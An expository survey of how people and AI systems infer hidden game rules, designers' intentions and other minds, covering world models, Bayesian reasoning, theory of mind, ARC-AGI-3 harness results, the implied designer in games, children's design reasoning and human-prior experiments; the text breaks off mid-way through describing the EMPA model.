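# How people and AI systems infer game rules, designers' intentions and other minds from experience

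## What has to be inferred, and what counts as evidence

People often have to act in settings nobody has explained, such as a new game, a stranger's kitchen or a ticket machine abroad. Within a few minutes they usually work out what the objects do, what counts as success, what the designer intended and what the other people present want. Cognitive scientists have studied these inferences for decades, often treating them separately. AI researchers took up the same questions when they began to ask whether their systems learn how an environment works or only which responses tend to be rewarded. Both groups like games because a game's designer can hide the rules completely and still record every move.

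A simple scene from an adventure game illustrates most of the problem. A player walks into a courtyard. There is a locked door in the far wall, a glowing key on a plinth and, beside a well, a character who asks for help. The game gives no instructions.

The player has to infer three things, each from different evidence. The first is how the game world works: whether the key fits the door, whether lifting the key springs a trap, and whether opening the door finishes the level. Trying the key in the lock will more or less settle whether it fits. The second is what the character wants, which the character hasn't said. The player can't test a wish the way they can test a key, so they have to infer it from what the character says and does. The third is why the game's designer put these things here. The designer probably made the key glow so that players would notice it, but the player never sees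 the designer at work and has only the finished courtyard as evidence.

### Rules, goals and world models

A *world model* is an internal representation of how an environment works that its holder can use to predict, explain and plan. The usual formal version comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn by acting and observing the results. At any moment the game is in a state *s*: where everything stands, what the player carries, which doors are open. The player takes an action *a*, and the game moves to a next state *s′*. A transition function, P(s′ | s, a), gives the probability of each possible next state. "Player at the door with the key presses *use*; door opens" is one entry in it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, define a world model as any approximation P̂ of this function whose error stays within some bound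 ε:

|P̂(s′ | s, a) − P(s′ | s, a)| ≤ ε

A player can know the transition function without knowing the goal, because two games could share every effect of every action and differ only in whether an open door wins or loses the level. Richens and colleagues represent a goal as a set of goal states plus a time condition (now, at the next step, or eventually). For example, a goal could be that the door is eventually open. A game can also chain several goals, such as taking the key, then opening the door, then going back to the well.

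*Hidden rules* are the effects of actions and the conditions for winning that the player isn't told and must discover. The ARC Prize Foundation's *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a set of games built to compare AI systems with people, is a pure case. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 coloured cells and has at most five keys, an undo and a click. According to *Can LLMs Improve Their Own Harness?* (2026), the player isn't told in advance what the objects represent, how the inputs affect them or what completes a level.

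Many games also hide part of the state. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) therefore adds an observation function, which specifies what the player can see of each state. The player in the courtyard can't see through the door, so a good model of the place has to include guesses about what is behind it.

Not everyone uses "world model" this way. According to *Agentic World Modeling* (2026), a vision researcher may judge a world model by how good its generated frames look, while a reinforcement learning practitioner asks whether it improves performance at a task, so their results can't be compared. Other researchers say that a network has a world model if it encodes the current state, such as where the pieces stand on a board. Richens and colleagues set that usage aside; a record of where the pieces are is not enough to predict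 what a move will do.

### Prior and posterior

A newcomer doesn't know the transition function. What the newcomer has is several guesses about it, held with different confidence. The *prior* is how probable the player judges a guess to be before some piece of evidence arrives, and the *posterior* is how probable the player judges it afterwards. Bayes' rule connects them, for a hypothesis *h* and evidence *e*:

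P(h | e) = P(e | h) × P(h) / P(e)

The term P(e | h), called the likelihood, is how strongly the hypothesis led one to expect the evidence.

Say the player gives 60% to "the glowing key opens this door" and 40% to "the door opens only after someone helps the character". The player tries the key and the door stays shut. This was certain to happen if the second hypothesis is true, but had only, say, a 10% chance if the first is true, because the player may have been standing on the wrong tile. The key hypothesis now has a weight of 0.6 × 0.1 = 0.06 and the other has 0.4 × 1 = 0.40, so the posterior probability of the key hypothesis is 0.06 / 0.46, about 13%. If the controls had seemed clumsy and the player had put the chance of failing with the right key at 50%, the posterior would have been 43%.

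The attempt was worth making because the hypotheses predicted different results. Walking around the well would not have helped to choose between them. Ying, Collins and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games*, argue that people learn from so little experience partly because they choose informative actions and partly because they start with useful priors. In their scheme, abstract knowledge (keys open things, games reward helpfulness) sets the prior over models of the particular game.

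ARC-AGI-3 would exclude the courtyard because such priors are so powerful. Its games contain no letters, numbers or recognisable real-world objects, and the paper gives keys as one example of what to leave out. Players may rely only on what the designers count as core knowledge: that objects persist, that some things are inside others, that things fall and bounce, and that some objects act on purpose.

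### Other minds, including the maker's

*Theory of mind* is the ability to attribute beliefs, desires and intentions to others and to use these to predict or explain their behaviour. The term comes from Premack and Woodruff (1978), who wrote about chimpanzees. They called it a theory because mental states can't be observed directly and attributing them makes it possible to predict behaviour.

Suppose the character by the well keeps peering down into it. The character may have dropped the key there and not noticed that it now sits on the plinth. If so, the player has to distinguish where the key is from where the character thinks it is, because only the character's belief predicts what the character will do next. *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (Hu, Sosa and Ullman, 2025) describes the classical account, in which people have a rough theory of how beliefs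 and desires produce actions and use it to infer beliefs and desires from the actions they see. *Inverse planning* is the version of this account that uses Bayes' rule.

Predicting what another agent will do is also different from acting on that prediction. *Position* (2024), a critique of existing tests, calls the first ability "literal" theory of mind and the second "functional". A player who predicts that the character will keep searching the well, but still waits for the character to come and open the door, has only literal theory of mind.

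*Designer intent* is what the maker of a game, tool or task meant its user to do or understand. To infer it, the player needs both of the other abilities, and a study of keys and doors shows why. In *Pragmatic Reasoning in Design*, Ying, Van Uitert and colleagues (2026) told 60 people which key opened which door in a small grid-world room. These participants placed the keys, which looked identical, on trays to help a later player who would not know which key was which. Another 50 people then saw the rooms with the keys in place and rated how likely each key was to open each door.

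In one room the key lay on a central tray, equally far from both doors. Distance gives no answer there. People nevertheless leaned towards door 2, and the reasoning that Ying and colleagues propose is easy to follow: had the key been for door 1, a helpful designer would have used one of the trays on the left. Their model of the user is Bayes' rule again:

P(key opens door | placement) ∝ P(placement | key opens door) × P(key opens door)

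The player evaluates a hypothesis about keys and doors by considering how likely the designer would be to choose the observed placement if the hypothesis were true. The designer weighs how clear a placement will be to the user against how far the user will have to walk. The player's only evidence of this reasoning is the arrangement itself. Unlike in most inferences about other agents, the player doesn't have to work out what the designer wants, since both already know that the designer wants to help.

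This account fits the choices of the people who placed the keys far better than one in which designers only save the user steps (correlations of 0.95 and 0.32). The gap is much smaller for the people who read the rooms, at 0.95 against 0.91 for a model that uses distance alone. Most rooms barely separate the two explanations, so the evidence that users think about the designer comes mainly from symmetrical layouts like the one above. The participants also knew that a person had designed the room to help them. A player in an ordinary game has to assume something similar. *The Implied Designer and the Experience of Gameworlds* (Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni, 2020) calls the maker whom the player imagines the "implied designer". This imagined designer may not match the real one, and the glowing key could be a trap.

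### When the player is a language model

A large language model (LLM) is a neural network trained on huge amounts of text and now usually also on images and code. By itself, it turns an input into an output and stops. An *LLM agent* is such a model acting step by step in an environment and receiving the results as input. The software around the model, called the *harness*, makes this possible. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) gives the equation agentic LLM = LLM + harness. According to *Natural-Language Agent Harnesses* (2026), the harness determines, among other things, what input the model receives, which tools it may call, where its memory is kept and when it stops.

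These details can greatly affect a score. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published by ARC Prize in September 2026, reports results for one model under two harnesses on the same semi-private set of games. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness, which carries forward only the notes the model chooses to keep, and 99.9% with a harness that also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between requests and compresses long histories. At the "high" reasoning-effort setting, the scores were 54.8% and 99.9%. Someone who saw only the lower score might well have concluded that the model lacked some ability to learn rules, when it actually lacked a way to retain its earlier reasoning.

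Van Duijn and colleagues cite a human parallel, the philosophical view that a notebook its owner reliably consults counts as part of the owner's memory. On that view, an LLM agent's world model might be in a file of notes or in a program the agent has written to simulate the game, and we should assess the whole system. Comparing that system with people needs care, however, because the people ARC Prize tested had no scratch pad or code interpreter.

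### Winning, understanding, and understanding as people do

If the player gets through the door, an observer might say that the player succeeded, that the player now has a reusable model of the game, or that the player arrived at that model as people generally do. Writers on AI often shift between these claims, although each needs different evidence.

The better scores measure how efficiently a player succeeds, as well as whether it does. ARC-AGI-3 measures *action efficiency* by counting the moves a player needs the first time it plays a game and comparing the count for each level with the median among people who completed that level. Only moves that affect the game count, so reasoning does not add to the total. With the memory-preserving harness, at its maximum reasoning setting, Astra beat the human median on 96% of levels. That is hard to do by blind trial, particularly as the benchmark's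 makers ran random play for up to a million steps to check that levels after the first aren't completed by luck. Efficient success in an unfamiliar game is therefore decent evidence that the player has learned something about its rules, though it doesn't show how much.

A model can predict accurately without having an accurate picture of what it is predicting. Van Duijn and colleagues recount a study of models trained on taxi rides in Manhattan, which predicted the next turn almost perfectly. When the researchers introduced valid but unusual detours, performance collapsed, and the street map they reconstructed from the predictions was full of impossible streets and flyovers. The opposite failure also occurs, when a player knows the rules but cannot find a winning sequence of moves. *DiG-bench* (2026), a benchmark of games whose rules the player must discover, includes a game that Gemini 3.1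 Pro could not beat even after the researchers gave it the true rules.

To test whether a player has a reusable model, researchers have to ask about something other than the task the player practised. Warrier and colleagues call such a question an *environment-level query* because its answer depends on how the whole environment works, not just on what the player has seen. They let the player explore a grid world with no goal, then cover part of a scene and ask what is there, change a rule and ask when things began to go differently, or set a target arrangement and ask for a plan. Someone who has only memorised a route to the exit will do badly on all three.

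Richens and colleagues prove that success does imply a model if it is broad enough. Take an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to *n* sub-goals, as well as any either-or choice between such sequences, and whose success rate is always at least (1 − δ) times the best possible. Then its choices alone determine an estimate of every transition probability P, with error at most

√( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

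One theorem shows that if an agent handles 51 sub-goals at 90% of the best possible rate, its estimate of the probability of a 50% event must be within about 0.11 of the truth. There is also a proof that the choices of an agent that pursues only immediate outcomes reveal nothing about such probabilities. The theorem assumes that the environment is finite, unchanging and fully visible to the agent, and that the agent is competent over a wide range of goals. A game with one way to win each level tests a much narrower range.

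The claim about human-like process is the hardest to support. Hu and colleagues separate two questions about theory of mind in language models, whether a model gives the answers people give and whether it computes them in the way people do. A system can give the right answers by a different process. A lookup table can return the product of two numbers without calculating it, and a robot programmed to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it detects a red dot would pass the mirror test, which psychologists use to see whether an animal or child recognises its own reflection. Hu and colleagues think the distinction explains much of the disagreement in the field, since most of the positive findings concern matching answers and most of the negative ones come from attempts to show that the computation differs.

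Evidence about process has to be more detailed than a score. One kind comes from comparing a computational model with people judgment by judgment, including in unusual cases where rival accounts predict different judgments, as the key-and-door study does. Researchers can also examine the inside of a neural network. Van Duijn and colleagues distinguish behavioural evidence from evidence that a network encodes a piece of information and evidence that it uses that information. Researchers test for use by altering the encoded information and checking whether the behaviour changes. For LLM agents in the middle of a task, Van Duijn and colleagues find almost no evidence of either encoding or use.

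They also warn against the opposite mistake, denying that a system has an ability because it failed one test or because it succeeds by an unfamiliar method. A child, for example, can fail a test of belief because the wording confused her. Psychologists also still disagree about whether people understand others by applying a theory of how minds work, by imagining themselves in the other's place, or by some mixture of the two, so anyone who claims that a language model understands others "as people do" has to say which of these they mean.

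## What people assume about the maker of a game or tool

A player who finds a glowing key in a courtyard treats it differently from a walker who finds a key on a forest path, because the player believes somebody put it there for players to find. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni built their account of the implied designer on this belief, and took that concept from literary criticism. In *The Rhetoric of Fiction* (1961), the critic Wayne Booth observed that readers form a picture of an author as they read, whatever the real author was like, and he called this figure the "implied author".

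Booth's idea helped with an old difficulty. Readers often understand a book even when they don't know the author's intentions or are wrong about them. Yet they still ask why the author mentions the unlocked window, and they skip over a typo because they assume it's an accident. Both facts make sense if readers are guided by the intentions they attribute to the author.

The implied designer is the equivalent figure in games. Players base it on their changing interpretation of the game, including its trailers and box art, and attribute to it all the intentions they think lie behind the game. One imagined designer can stand for the hundreds of people who may have made the game. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni acknowledge that the process is circular, since players infer the designer from the game and then interpret the game in light of that designer. Players can revise their idea of the designer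 with each new room. That idea also affects what they do, so misjudging the designer may lead a player to walk through the wrong door, not just misread a scene as a reader might.

### Reading the cues

Some cues in games are explicit, such as pop-up text that names the button for jumping. Others need interpretation. A trail of blood across a floor suggests what happened in the room and where to go next. Enemies that are far too strong suggest that the designer wanted players to come back after gaining strength elsewhere. If the game hands out coins or experience points, the player concludes that whatever they just did is worth doing again.

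Experienced players also notice cues that nobody meant as messages. When a game suddenly saves itself, or a corridor contains unusually many health items, they expect a hard fight. They reason that a designer wouldn't provide that many health items unless the player was about to need them, and that a designer who puts a restart point there probably expects the player to die soon.

Most of what players assume about a designer depends on their knowledge of other games. People who have played the *Dark Souls* series bring expectations from it to *Sekiro*, because the same company made both. Genre also creates expectations, which designers can exploit. *Gone Home* (2013) opens like a horror game, with a deserted house, a stormy night and a note on the door from someone begging the visitor not to go digging around, but it turns out to be a love story about growing up. Players who had read about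 it beforehand assumed the designer wanted them to expect a fright but not to get one, and they explored the house differently.

The effect of this knowledge is easiest to see in people who lack it. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni describe videos from a YouTube channel in which older people try well-known games. In *The Last of Us* (2013), the opening film scenes switch to a view from behind the character just after someone asks her to look for her dad. Regular players take the change of camera as a cue to start moving, but these players waited. One man complained that the character wasn't doing anything, and the film crew had to tell the players to use the controller. In *Grand Theft Auto V*, a crime game, many of the same people drove very carefully and stopped at every red light. When asked why she had braked so sharply, one woman said there was a stop sign. She had taken the sign as an instruction,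 which it would have been in a driving-school simulator.

### The fallen sword

In *The Legend of Zelda: The Wind Waker* (2002), the player has to get through a maze of rooms, each with four identical doors and an enemy, Phantom Ganon, who carries a sword. When the player defeats him, the sword drops, balances on its tip and then falls with its hilt pointing to the correct door. Nobody would choose a route this way in a real building, but the rooms offer almost no other clues, and Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni say that many players follow the sword instinctively.

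Bayes' rule shows why this is sensible even for a player who has doubts. The numbers here are illustrative. Say the player thinks it equally likely that the sword is a deliberate clue and that it means nothing. If it is a clue, the door it indicates is certainly right. If it means nothing, that door has the same one-in-four chance as the others. So

P(indicated door is right) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.25 = 0.625

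A player who picked at random would be right 25% of the time. Now suppose the indicated door does turn out to be right. The probability that the sword is a clue becomes

P(clue | success) = (0.5 × 1) / 0.625 = 0.8

In the next room, the indicated door is right with probability 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.85. A second success raises the probability of the clue hypothesis to about 0.94.

But a sword has two ends, and a player could take the blade for the pointer. If the player divides the 0.5 equally between hilt and blade, follows the blade and finds that the door is wrong, the blade is ruled out, but the probability that the hilt is the pointer rises from 0.25 to 0.4. It rises because a wrong door was certain if the hilt was the pointer and only 75% likely if the sword meant nothing. Following the hilt in the next room would succeed 55% of the time. The player's confidence that the designer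 left a clue falls only from 0.5 to 0.4. Belief in a purposeful designer can survive a failure like this because there is usually another purpose to try, which also makes the belief hard to refute.

### Why players expect a solution

Players tend to assume they can get past any obstacle. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni trace this to the implied designer. If somebody made the obstacle for players to overcome, a locked door suggests there is a key somewhere in the same world. They use this to explain players' "often-astounding tenacity" with puzzles.

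Another illustrative calculation shows how much difference the assumption can make. A player is 95% sure that a key exists and searches half of the places where it could be without finding it. That search would fail half the time even if the key existed, so the player is still about 90% sure. Someone looking for a key in a derelict building might start at 20%, and the same failed search would lower that to 11%. The player therefore has more reason to keep looking, although both have seen the same evidence.

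The implied designer can also give players a reason to give up. A steep mountain range or a vast body of water probably marks the edge of an otherwise open game world, so experienced players don't spend long trying to cross it.

A red herring is something a designer includes to mislead players or distract them from what matters. It works because players correctly assume that everything is there for a reason, but mistake what the reason is. A designer can't use the trick constantly, though. If the sword in the maze always pointed to a wrong door, players who noticed could use it to rule out that door, improving their chance of guessing correctly from one in four to one in three.

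Players judge glitches the opposite way, as accidents. If a chair hangs in mid-air because of a programming error, a player who recognises the error doesn't ask what the floating chair means. Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni discuss the game scholar Espen Aarseth's idea that people playing a game full of bugs treat it as a flawed version of another game, the one without the bugs. They discount the chair much as readers discount a typo, but first they have to decide that it is an accident. For that they again rely on their picture of the designer, since in a surreal game the chair might well be a clue.

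### Whether the designer's intention matters

The most important event in a game is sometimes an accident. *Death Loop as a Feature* (Leino, 2012) describes one in *Fallout: New Vegas*. A scorpion poisoned Leino's character in a motel room, and the game immediately saved itself, as it seems to do whenever a player finds a new place. Food and medicine only delayed the character's death, and each reload brought back the same fight and the same poison. Loading the only other save meant losing several hours of play. The autosave was not a hint from a designer, and the assumption that every problem has a solution was close to useless. Leino learned only later that typed commands offered a way out.

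Leino uses the incident to argue that scholars should stop treating the intended game as the real one. The rules of Monopoly exist only while the players follow them; when they stop, a hotel is a piece of red plastic. A computer game, however, behaves according to its code, whatever anybody believes the rules to be. Even the designer's list of rules is therefore a description of how the software behaves, like a meteorologist's account of why one weather system replaces another. Leino thinks scholars should study the artefact as it exists, including its death loops, unless they are researching game design.

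Nguyen (2019), in *The right way to play a game*, defends the designer's authority by arguing that a game, like a more traditional artwork, consists partly of prescriptions about how people should encounter it. The prescriptions go beyond obeying the rules and trying to win. For example, some games require moderate skill, and others require the player to belong to a community whose strategies keep changing. Nguyen holds that people may ignore the prescriptions, but then they aren't playing the actual game.

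*SOMA* (2015), a horror game, is an awkward case for Nguyen. As Pixel Poppers' *The Designer is Dead* recounts, its director wanted the monsters to make players feel that this was an unpleasant world, but some players found them a nuisance. A fan released a modification that stopped the monsters from attacking. It became the game's most popular modification on the Steam store, and the studio then added an official version. Taken strictly, Nguyen's view seems to imply that people who used the fan's modification weren't playing *SOMA*, but that people who used the studio's similar version were.

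Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni are concerned with how people play, not how they should. They object that neither position explains this, since players act on the intentions they infer, whether or not the designer had them. Inferred and real intentions can differ completely. In *Katamari Damacy* (2004), the player rolls a sticky ball to collect everyday objects, and one reviewer called it the happiest game they had ever played. Five years later its director, Keita Takahashi, said it expressed a cynical view of consumer society. Most players had imagined a cheerful designer who didn't exist, but they had still played the game perfectly well.

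For the narrower problem of learning hidden rules, Leino's point is compatible with Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni's. The imagined designer shapes the player's prior expectations about the rules, but the code provides the evidence that confirms or refutes them, so a player who has correctly understood what the designer wanted can still die of the scorpion's poison.

### What watching people play can show

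The examples from games so far are observations rather than experiments, and each can be interpreted in other ways. The woman who stopped at the stop sign may have inferred a law-abiding designer, or she may have braked out of habit from driving. The people who waited in *The Last of Us* may have thought that the film was still running, or been unsure how to hold a controller in front of a camera crew. A player might follow the fallen sword without thinking about Nintendo, because only the sword distinguishes one door from another.

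Such cases are still useful. One player who sits and waits is enough to refute the claim that everybody understands the camera change without explanation. *Katamari Damacy* shows that a game can work well while most players are wrong about its maker's attitude. Close interpretation also identifies cues that an experimenter might miss, such as the autosave. But it can't establish that beliefs about a designer *caused* a choice, or how many players make the inference.

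To test whether assumptions about a designer affect players' choices, researchers have to keep the scene the same and change what people believe about its origin. They could tell half the players that a designer animated the sword's fall and the other half that it falls at random. If both groups chose the same doors equally often, believing in a designer would not be affecting their choices. The key-and-door experiment came close to this by including rooms where players could not choose a door by distance alone. Psychologists have run comparisons of this kind for decades with things simpler than games.

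### The design stance

Much of that research takes its vocabulary from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. His *Intentional Systems* (1971) describes three ways to predict a chess computer's moves. A person who knows the program can work through its instructions and assume that nothing breaks (the design stance). An engineer could in principle trace the electrical currents instead (the physical stance). An opponent who can do neither may work out the best move for a player who wants checkmate and knows the position (the intentional stance).

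We take the design stance towards ordinary objects all the time. One of Dennett's examples is "Strike the match and it will light", which a person can say without knowing anything about phosphorus. Predictions from the design stance fail when an object malfunctions. To predict a malfunction, one has to look at the object's actual state.

Psychologists use "design stance" slightly differently. For Kelemen and Carey (2007), in *The Essence of Artifacts*, it means understanding an object through its history. Somebody made the object to do a job, and that job explains its form and what kind of thing it is. A coffee mug holds pencils just as well as coffee, but it was made to hold coffee. Dennett came to reject the idea that the maker has a special role. *Artifacts and Original Intent* (Barrett, Laurence and Margolis, 2008) quotes his later remark that "the inventor is just another user".

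In most experiments, adults judge an object by what its maker intended it to be. Kelemen and Carey describe one in which people heard about an object that had all the features of an umbrella but whose creator had intended it as a lampshade. The participants judged it to be a lampshade. In another, which Barrett and colleagues discuss, one person makes an object for watering flowers and someone else uses it to make tea. About 80% of adults went by the original purpose.

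Nearly all of this work studied people in rich countries full of factory-made goods, so Barrett and colleagues told similar stories to students in the UK and to the Shuar, who live by hunting and gardening in the Ecuadorian Amazon. In one story, a man weaves an object from string to catch fish. The river carries it off, and another man finds it, hangs it between two trees and always rests in it. Both groups tended to call such objects by the name that fitted the maker's purpose, even when the finder's whole community used such things in the new way.

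People don't always classify an object by its maker's stated intention. One study involved a rubber sphere with a large suction cup, pulled by a team of dolphins. Its makers sold it to carry people over water, but participants declined to call it a boat. Kelemen and Carey reply that people weigh everything they know about an object and look for the best explanation, and that these participants probably didn't believe anyone would design a boat that way. This reply is plausible and fits the account of players above, who also reason about what a sensible designer would do. But it makes the theory harder to test, because its defenders can explain a judgment against the stated intention by saying that the participants didn't believe it.

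The psychologist Paul Bloom thinks the relevant intention is to make a thing of a certain kind, whatever its use. Someone could make a chair for a museum without intending anyone to sit on it. Bloom also points out that a house can become a church because of what later users intend. Barrett and colleagues question the method, including their own use of it. "If you had to choose, is it a fishing net or a hammock?" is an odd question, and people's answers may reflect what they think the experimenter wants.

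### How children come to think about design

Young children often see purpose in natural objects as well as artefacts. Kelemen (1999), in *The scope of teleological thinking in preschool children*, had two characters disagree about whether various things were "made for something". Children aged 4 and 5 said that natural objects, such as icebergs, were made for something in 73% of cases, compared with 33% for adults. For artefacts, such as jeans, the figures were 83% for children and 96% for adults.

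Kelemen then tested whether people say a thing is for its original function or for a later use. Thirty-two children of the same ages and 32 students heard stories about invented objects and strange animal body parts. In one, Ben made a thing to stretch clothes, and Jane used it to exercise her bad back. Asked what the thing was for, both age groups mostly gave the original function. When Jane's use was a single accident, 16% of the children's answers and 10% of the adults' favoured it. When she used the thing on purpose every day, the figures were 39% and 13%. The difference between the age groups did not depend reliably on the kind of use, but with only eight children in each version, the experiment could easily have missed such an effect. In similar studies by German and Johnson, 5-year-olds chose the new use as often as the original one.

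Another method tests whether knowing what an object is for makes it harder for a child to use it for something else. In a classic task from 1945, Karl Duncker asked adults to fix a candle to a wall with a box of tacks and some matches. The solution is to use the box as a shelf. People find this solution more slowly, or not at all, if the box is full of tacks when they first see it, an effect called *functional fixedness*.

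German and Defeyter (2000), in *Immunity to functional fixedness in young children*, adapted this for 60 children aged 5, 6 and 7. To help a toy bear reach a high shelf, the children had to turn over a box and build a tower of bricks on it. Among the children who solved the problem, 5-year-olds took 45 seconds on average and 7-year-olds took 115 when the box had first held the bricks. When the box had stood empty beside the bricks, the 5-year-olds took 56 seconds and the 7-year-olds 29. These averages are not very reliable, because each group had only ten children and not all of them solved the problem. But a larger repetition found the same pattern: after seeing the box used as a container, 64% of the 5-year-olds and only 18% of the 7-year-olds thought of standing on it.

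Defeyter and German (2003), in *Acquiring an understanding of design*, used invented tools to rule out the explanation that older children have just seen more boxes with things in them. A toy was stuck in a transparent tube, and only one of the available objects was long and thin enough to push it out. In one experiment that object was a pencil or a straw. In the other it was a stick no child had seen before, which lit up a cup or played a note when the experimenter put it into a special box. Each experiment had 120 children, and the table gives the percentage who reached for the right tool first.

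| Tools, and what the children saw beforehand | Age 5 | Age 6 | Age 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pencil and straw, with a demonstration of their use | 60% | 40% | 40% |
| Pencil and straw, no demonstration | 80% | 80% | 95% |
| Invented sticks, with a demonstration of their use | 75% | 35% | 40% |
| Invented sticks, no demonstration | 75% | 95% | 80% |

All the children who saw the invented sticks in use could say what the sticks were for, so the age groups didn't differ in that knowledge. Defeyter and German conclude that a 5-year-old thinks an object is for whatever someone wants to do with it, while by about 6 a child thinks it has one proper purpose. That seems right, but the experimenter said only that a puppet used the stick for making light, and didn't mention a maker. The older children may have been thinking of the stick's designer, its normal use, or what the experimenter wanted them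 to do with it.

Other experiments find that children consider makers' intentions at a much younger age. Three-year-olds usually give the same name to new objects of the same shape. In *Children's Reliance on Creator's Intent in Extending Names for Artifacts*, they stopped doing so when they were told why two objects looked alike even though their makers had meant them to be different. Asher and Kemler Nelson (2008), in *Was It Designed To Do That?*, let children aged 3 and 4 ask about unfamiliar objects. The children kept asking if the adult demonstrated a use that the object's structure didn't account for. In *Two- And Three-Year-Olds Infer And Reason About Design Intentions*, children aged 2 to 4 saw versions of familiar objects that didn't work. They were more willing to use the ordinary name for a broken object than for one with added features that looked deliberate, though nobody told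 them how either had come about.

Part of the disagreement about age probably comes from differences between the tasks. Defeyter, Hearing and German (2009) concluded that, throughout development, people use different information to judge what an object is for than to decide what kind of thing it is. A child may therefore consider the maker's intention when naming a cup, several years before the cup's purpose stops her from seeing that she could stand on it.

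## How people learn an unfamiliar game

An adult who starts a new game already knows a lot about keys, ladders and monsters, and has usually played other games. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* (2018), Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues kept players from using one kind of this knowledge at a time to measure how much it helps.

Researchers built a small platform game in which the player runs, jumps and climbs between ledges to collect a key and then reach a door at the top of the screen. Touching an angry pink blob, landing on spikes or falling off the bottom sends the player back to the start. The researchers then made other versions, most of which changed only how things looked and kept the same layout, reward and shortest route. A separate group of 120 people played each version online. The researchers told them to finish as quickly as possible using the arrow keys, but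 did not tell them what finishing involved.

| Version of the game | What players could no longer rely on | Average time (minutes) | Average deaths |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | – | 1.8 | 3.3 |
| Ladders need alternating left and right presses | The usual way to climb | 3.6 | 6 |
| Objects and ladders are plain coloured blocks | What things mean | 4.3 | 11.1 |
| Empty space looks like platforms and ladders | Seeing where one can walk or climb | 4.7 | 10.7 |
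| Pictures mislead (dangers look like treats, the key and door look dangerous) | What things mean, now reversed | 6.1 | 13.7 |
| As in the empty-space version, and every platform and ladder looks different | Similar things behaving similarly | 7.6 | 14.8 |
| Plain blocks, with decoy blocks everywhere else | Telling objects from background | 7.7 | 20.2 |
| All the cues about objects hidden | All of the above except the way to climb | about 20 | about 40 |

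Two of these versions add a change to another version, so each is best compared with the version it builds on. Decoys added 3.4 minutes to the 4.3 that people needed with plain blocks alone. Giving every platform and ladder its own look added 2.9 minutes to the 4.7 for the version with disguised empty space. Both increases are larger than the 2.5 minutes added by replacing the original pictures with plain blocks. Dubey and colleagues conclude that general expectations, such as that distinct objects are worth visiting, matter even more than specific ones, such as that keys open doors. The decoy version shows why, because a player facing a few plain blocks can walk up to each and see what happens, but when blocks cover everything, finding one real object gives no hint about where to look next.

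When the researchers hid all the object cues at once, players wandered almost at random. Many gave up, even though the researchers raised the payment from $1 to $2.25, and many said they could finish only by memorising the game. The average of 20 minutes probably understates the difficulty, because the time limit was 30 minutes and people who quit had no finishing time.

Players also rely on expectations about physics and controls. Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the average time to about three minutes, and so did reversing the arrow keys.

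Redrawing a game might make it harder by cluttering the screen. To check this, Dubey and colleagues gave redrawn versions of a smaller game to a learning program that started with no knowledge of keys or ladders. Its curiosity-based method rewarded it for reaching situations it couldn't yet predict. Hiding meanings, objects or places to walk made no reliable difference to the program. Removing visual similarity nearly doubled the number of steps it needed. The researchers attribute this to its type of neural network, which detects the same patterns anywhere in an image. The results are useful evidence against the clutter explanation, but they come from five successful runs per version of an easier game, and clutter could still interfere with human vision more than with a network.

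The ranking also roughly matches the order in which infants acquire these kinds of knowledge. Two-month-old babies already expect an object to move as a connected whole, but they begin to recognise particular objects quickly at about 18 to 24 months. Dubey and colleagues suggest that the earlier a kind of knowledge appears, the more a player depends on it. However, the ranking comes from one game, and a different game could easily make ladders matter more than similarity.

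### Keys, and how designers use keys

In the original game, nearly everyone went to the key before the door. When plain blocks replaced the pictures, only 42 of the 120 players reached the key first. Those players also took longer to get from the key to the door, even as a share of their total playing time. Dubey and colleagues conclude that people use the pictures to work out what the game will reward.

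The experiment doesn't show which knowledge players use when they see the pictures. They may use only ordinary knowledge about keys, or they may also assume, as Van de Mosselaer and Gualeni would expect, that a designer put this key here for this door. Replacing the key with a plain block keeps them from using either kind of knowledge. To separate the two, researchers would have to keep the pictures and vary what players believe about who placed the objects.

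Dubey and colleagues say they did not study people's general knowledge of games, such as that games have goals and that moving up and to the right usually means progress. Such knowledge may well explain another of their results. They made a very simple game with a robot, a princess and rewards hidden in the empty space. All 30 players assumed the princess was the goal and went straight to her, which ended the game. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward as they did. The players' guess was sensible, since few designers would show a princess and hide the rewards in empty space, but nothing in the game indicated that reaching her was the aim.

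### Learning a game as a theory

Prior knowledge explains only part of why people learn games so fast. Even with plain blocks, players needed little more than four minutes on average. One proposed explanation for this speed is theory-based reinforcement learning, in which a player builds a small causal theory of the game that covers what kinds of things there are, what happens when they touch and how to win. The player then uses the theory to decide what to try next and how to reach the goal.

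Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021), in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, turned this idea into a program, EMPA (the Exploring, Modeling and Planning Agent). EMPA expresses its theories in the Video Game Description Language, a simple notation for two-dimensional games. A description in this language has three parts:

- the classes of object and how each one moves (whether it stays still, wanders, or chases something, for instance);
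- the effect of contact between each pair of classes, such as pushing, destroying or picking up;
- the conditions for winning and losing, which for EMPA always mean that the number of objects of some class has reached zero, as in "win if no blue objects are left".

A description of this kind is a program that can simulate the game, so it is a world model in the sense of Richens and colleagues. Learning a game is then a case of *program induction*, the search for a program that reproduces the observations made so far. Some LLM agents now do something similar by writing ordinary code. Even EMPA's limited language allows more than 3.6 × 10³⁷ possible descriptions of a game with only ten classes of object, so the search is large.

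EMPA scores a description θ with Bayes' rule, using the states *s* it has seen and the actions *a* it has taken:

p(θ | s, a) ∝ p(s | θ, a) × p(θ)

It treats every description as equally probable at the start, so differences in the score come entirely from the likelihood, p(s | θ, a). At each step of the game, the likelihood is the product of three terms:

p(win, loss or continue) × p(collisions) × p(movements of everything else)

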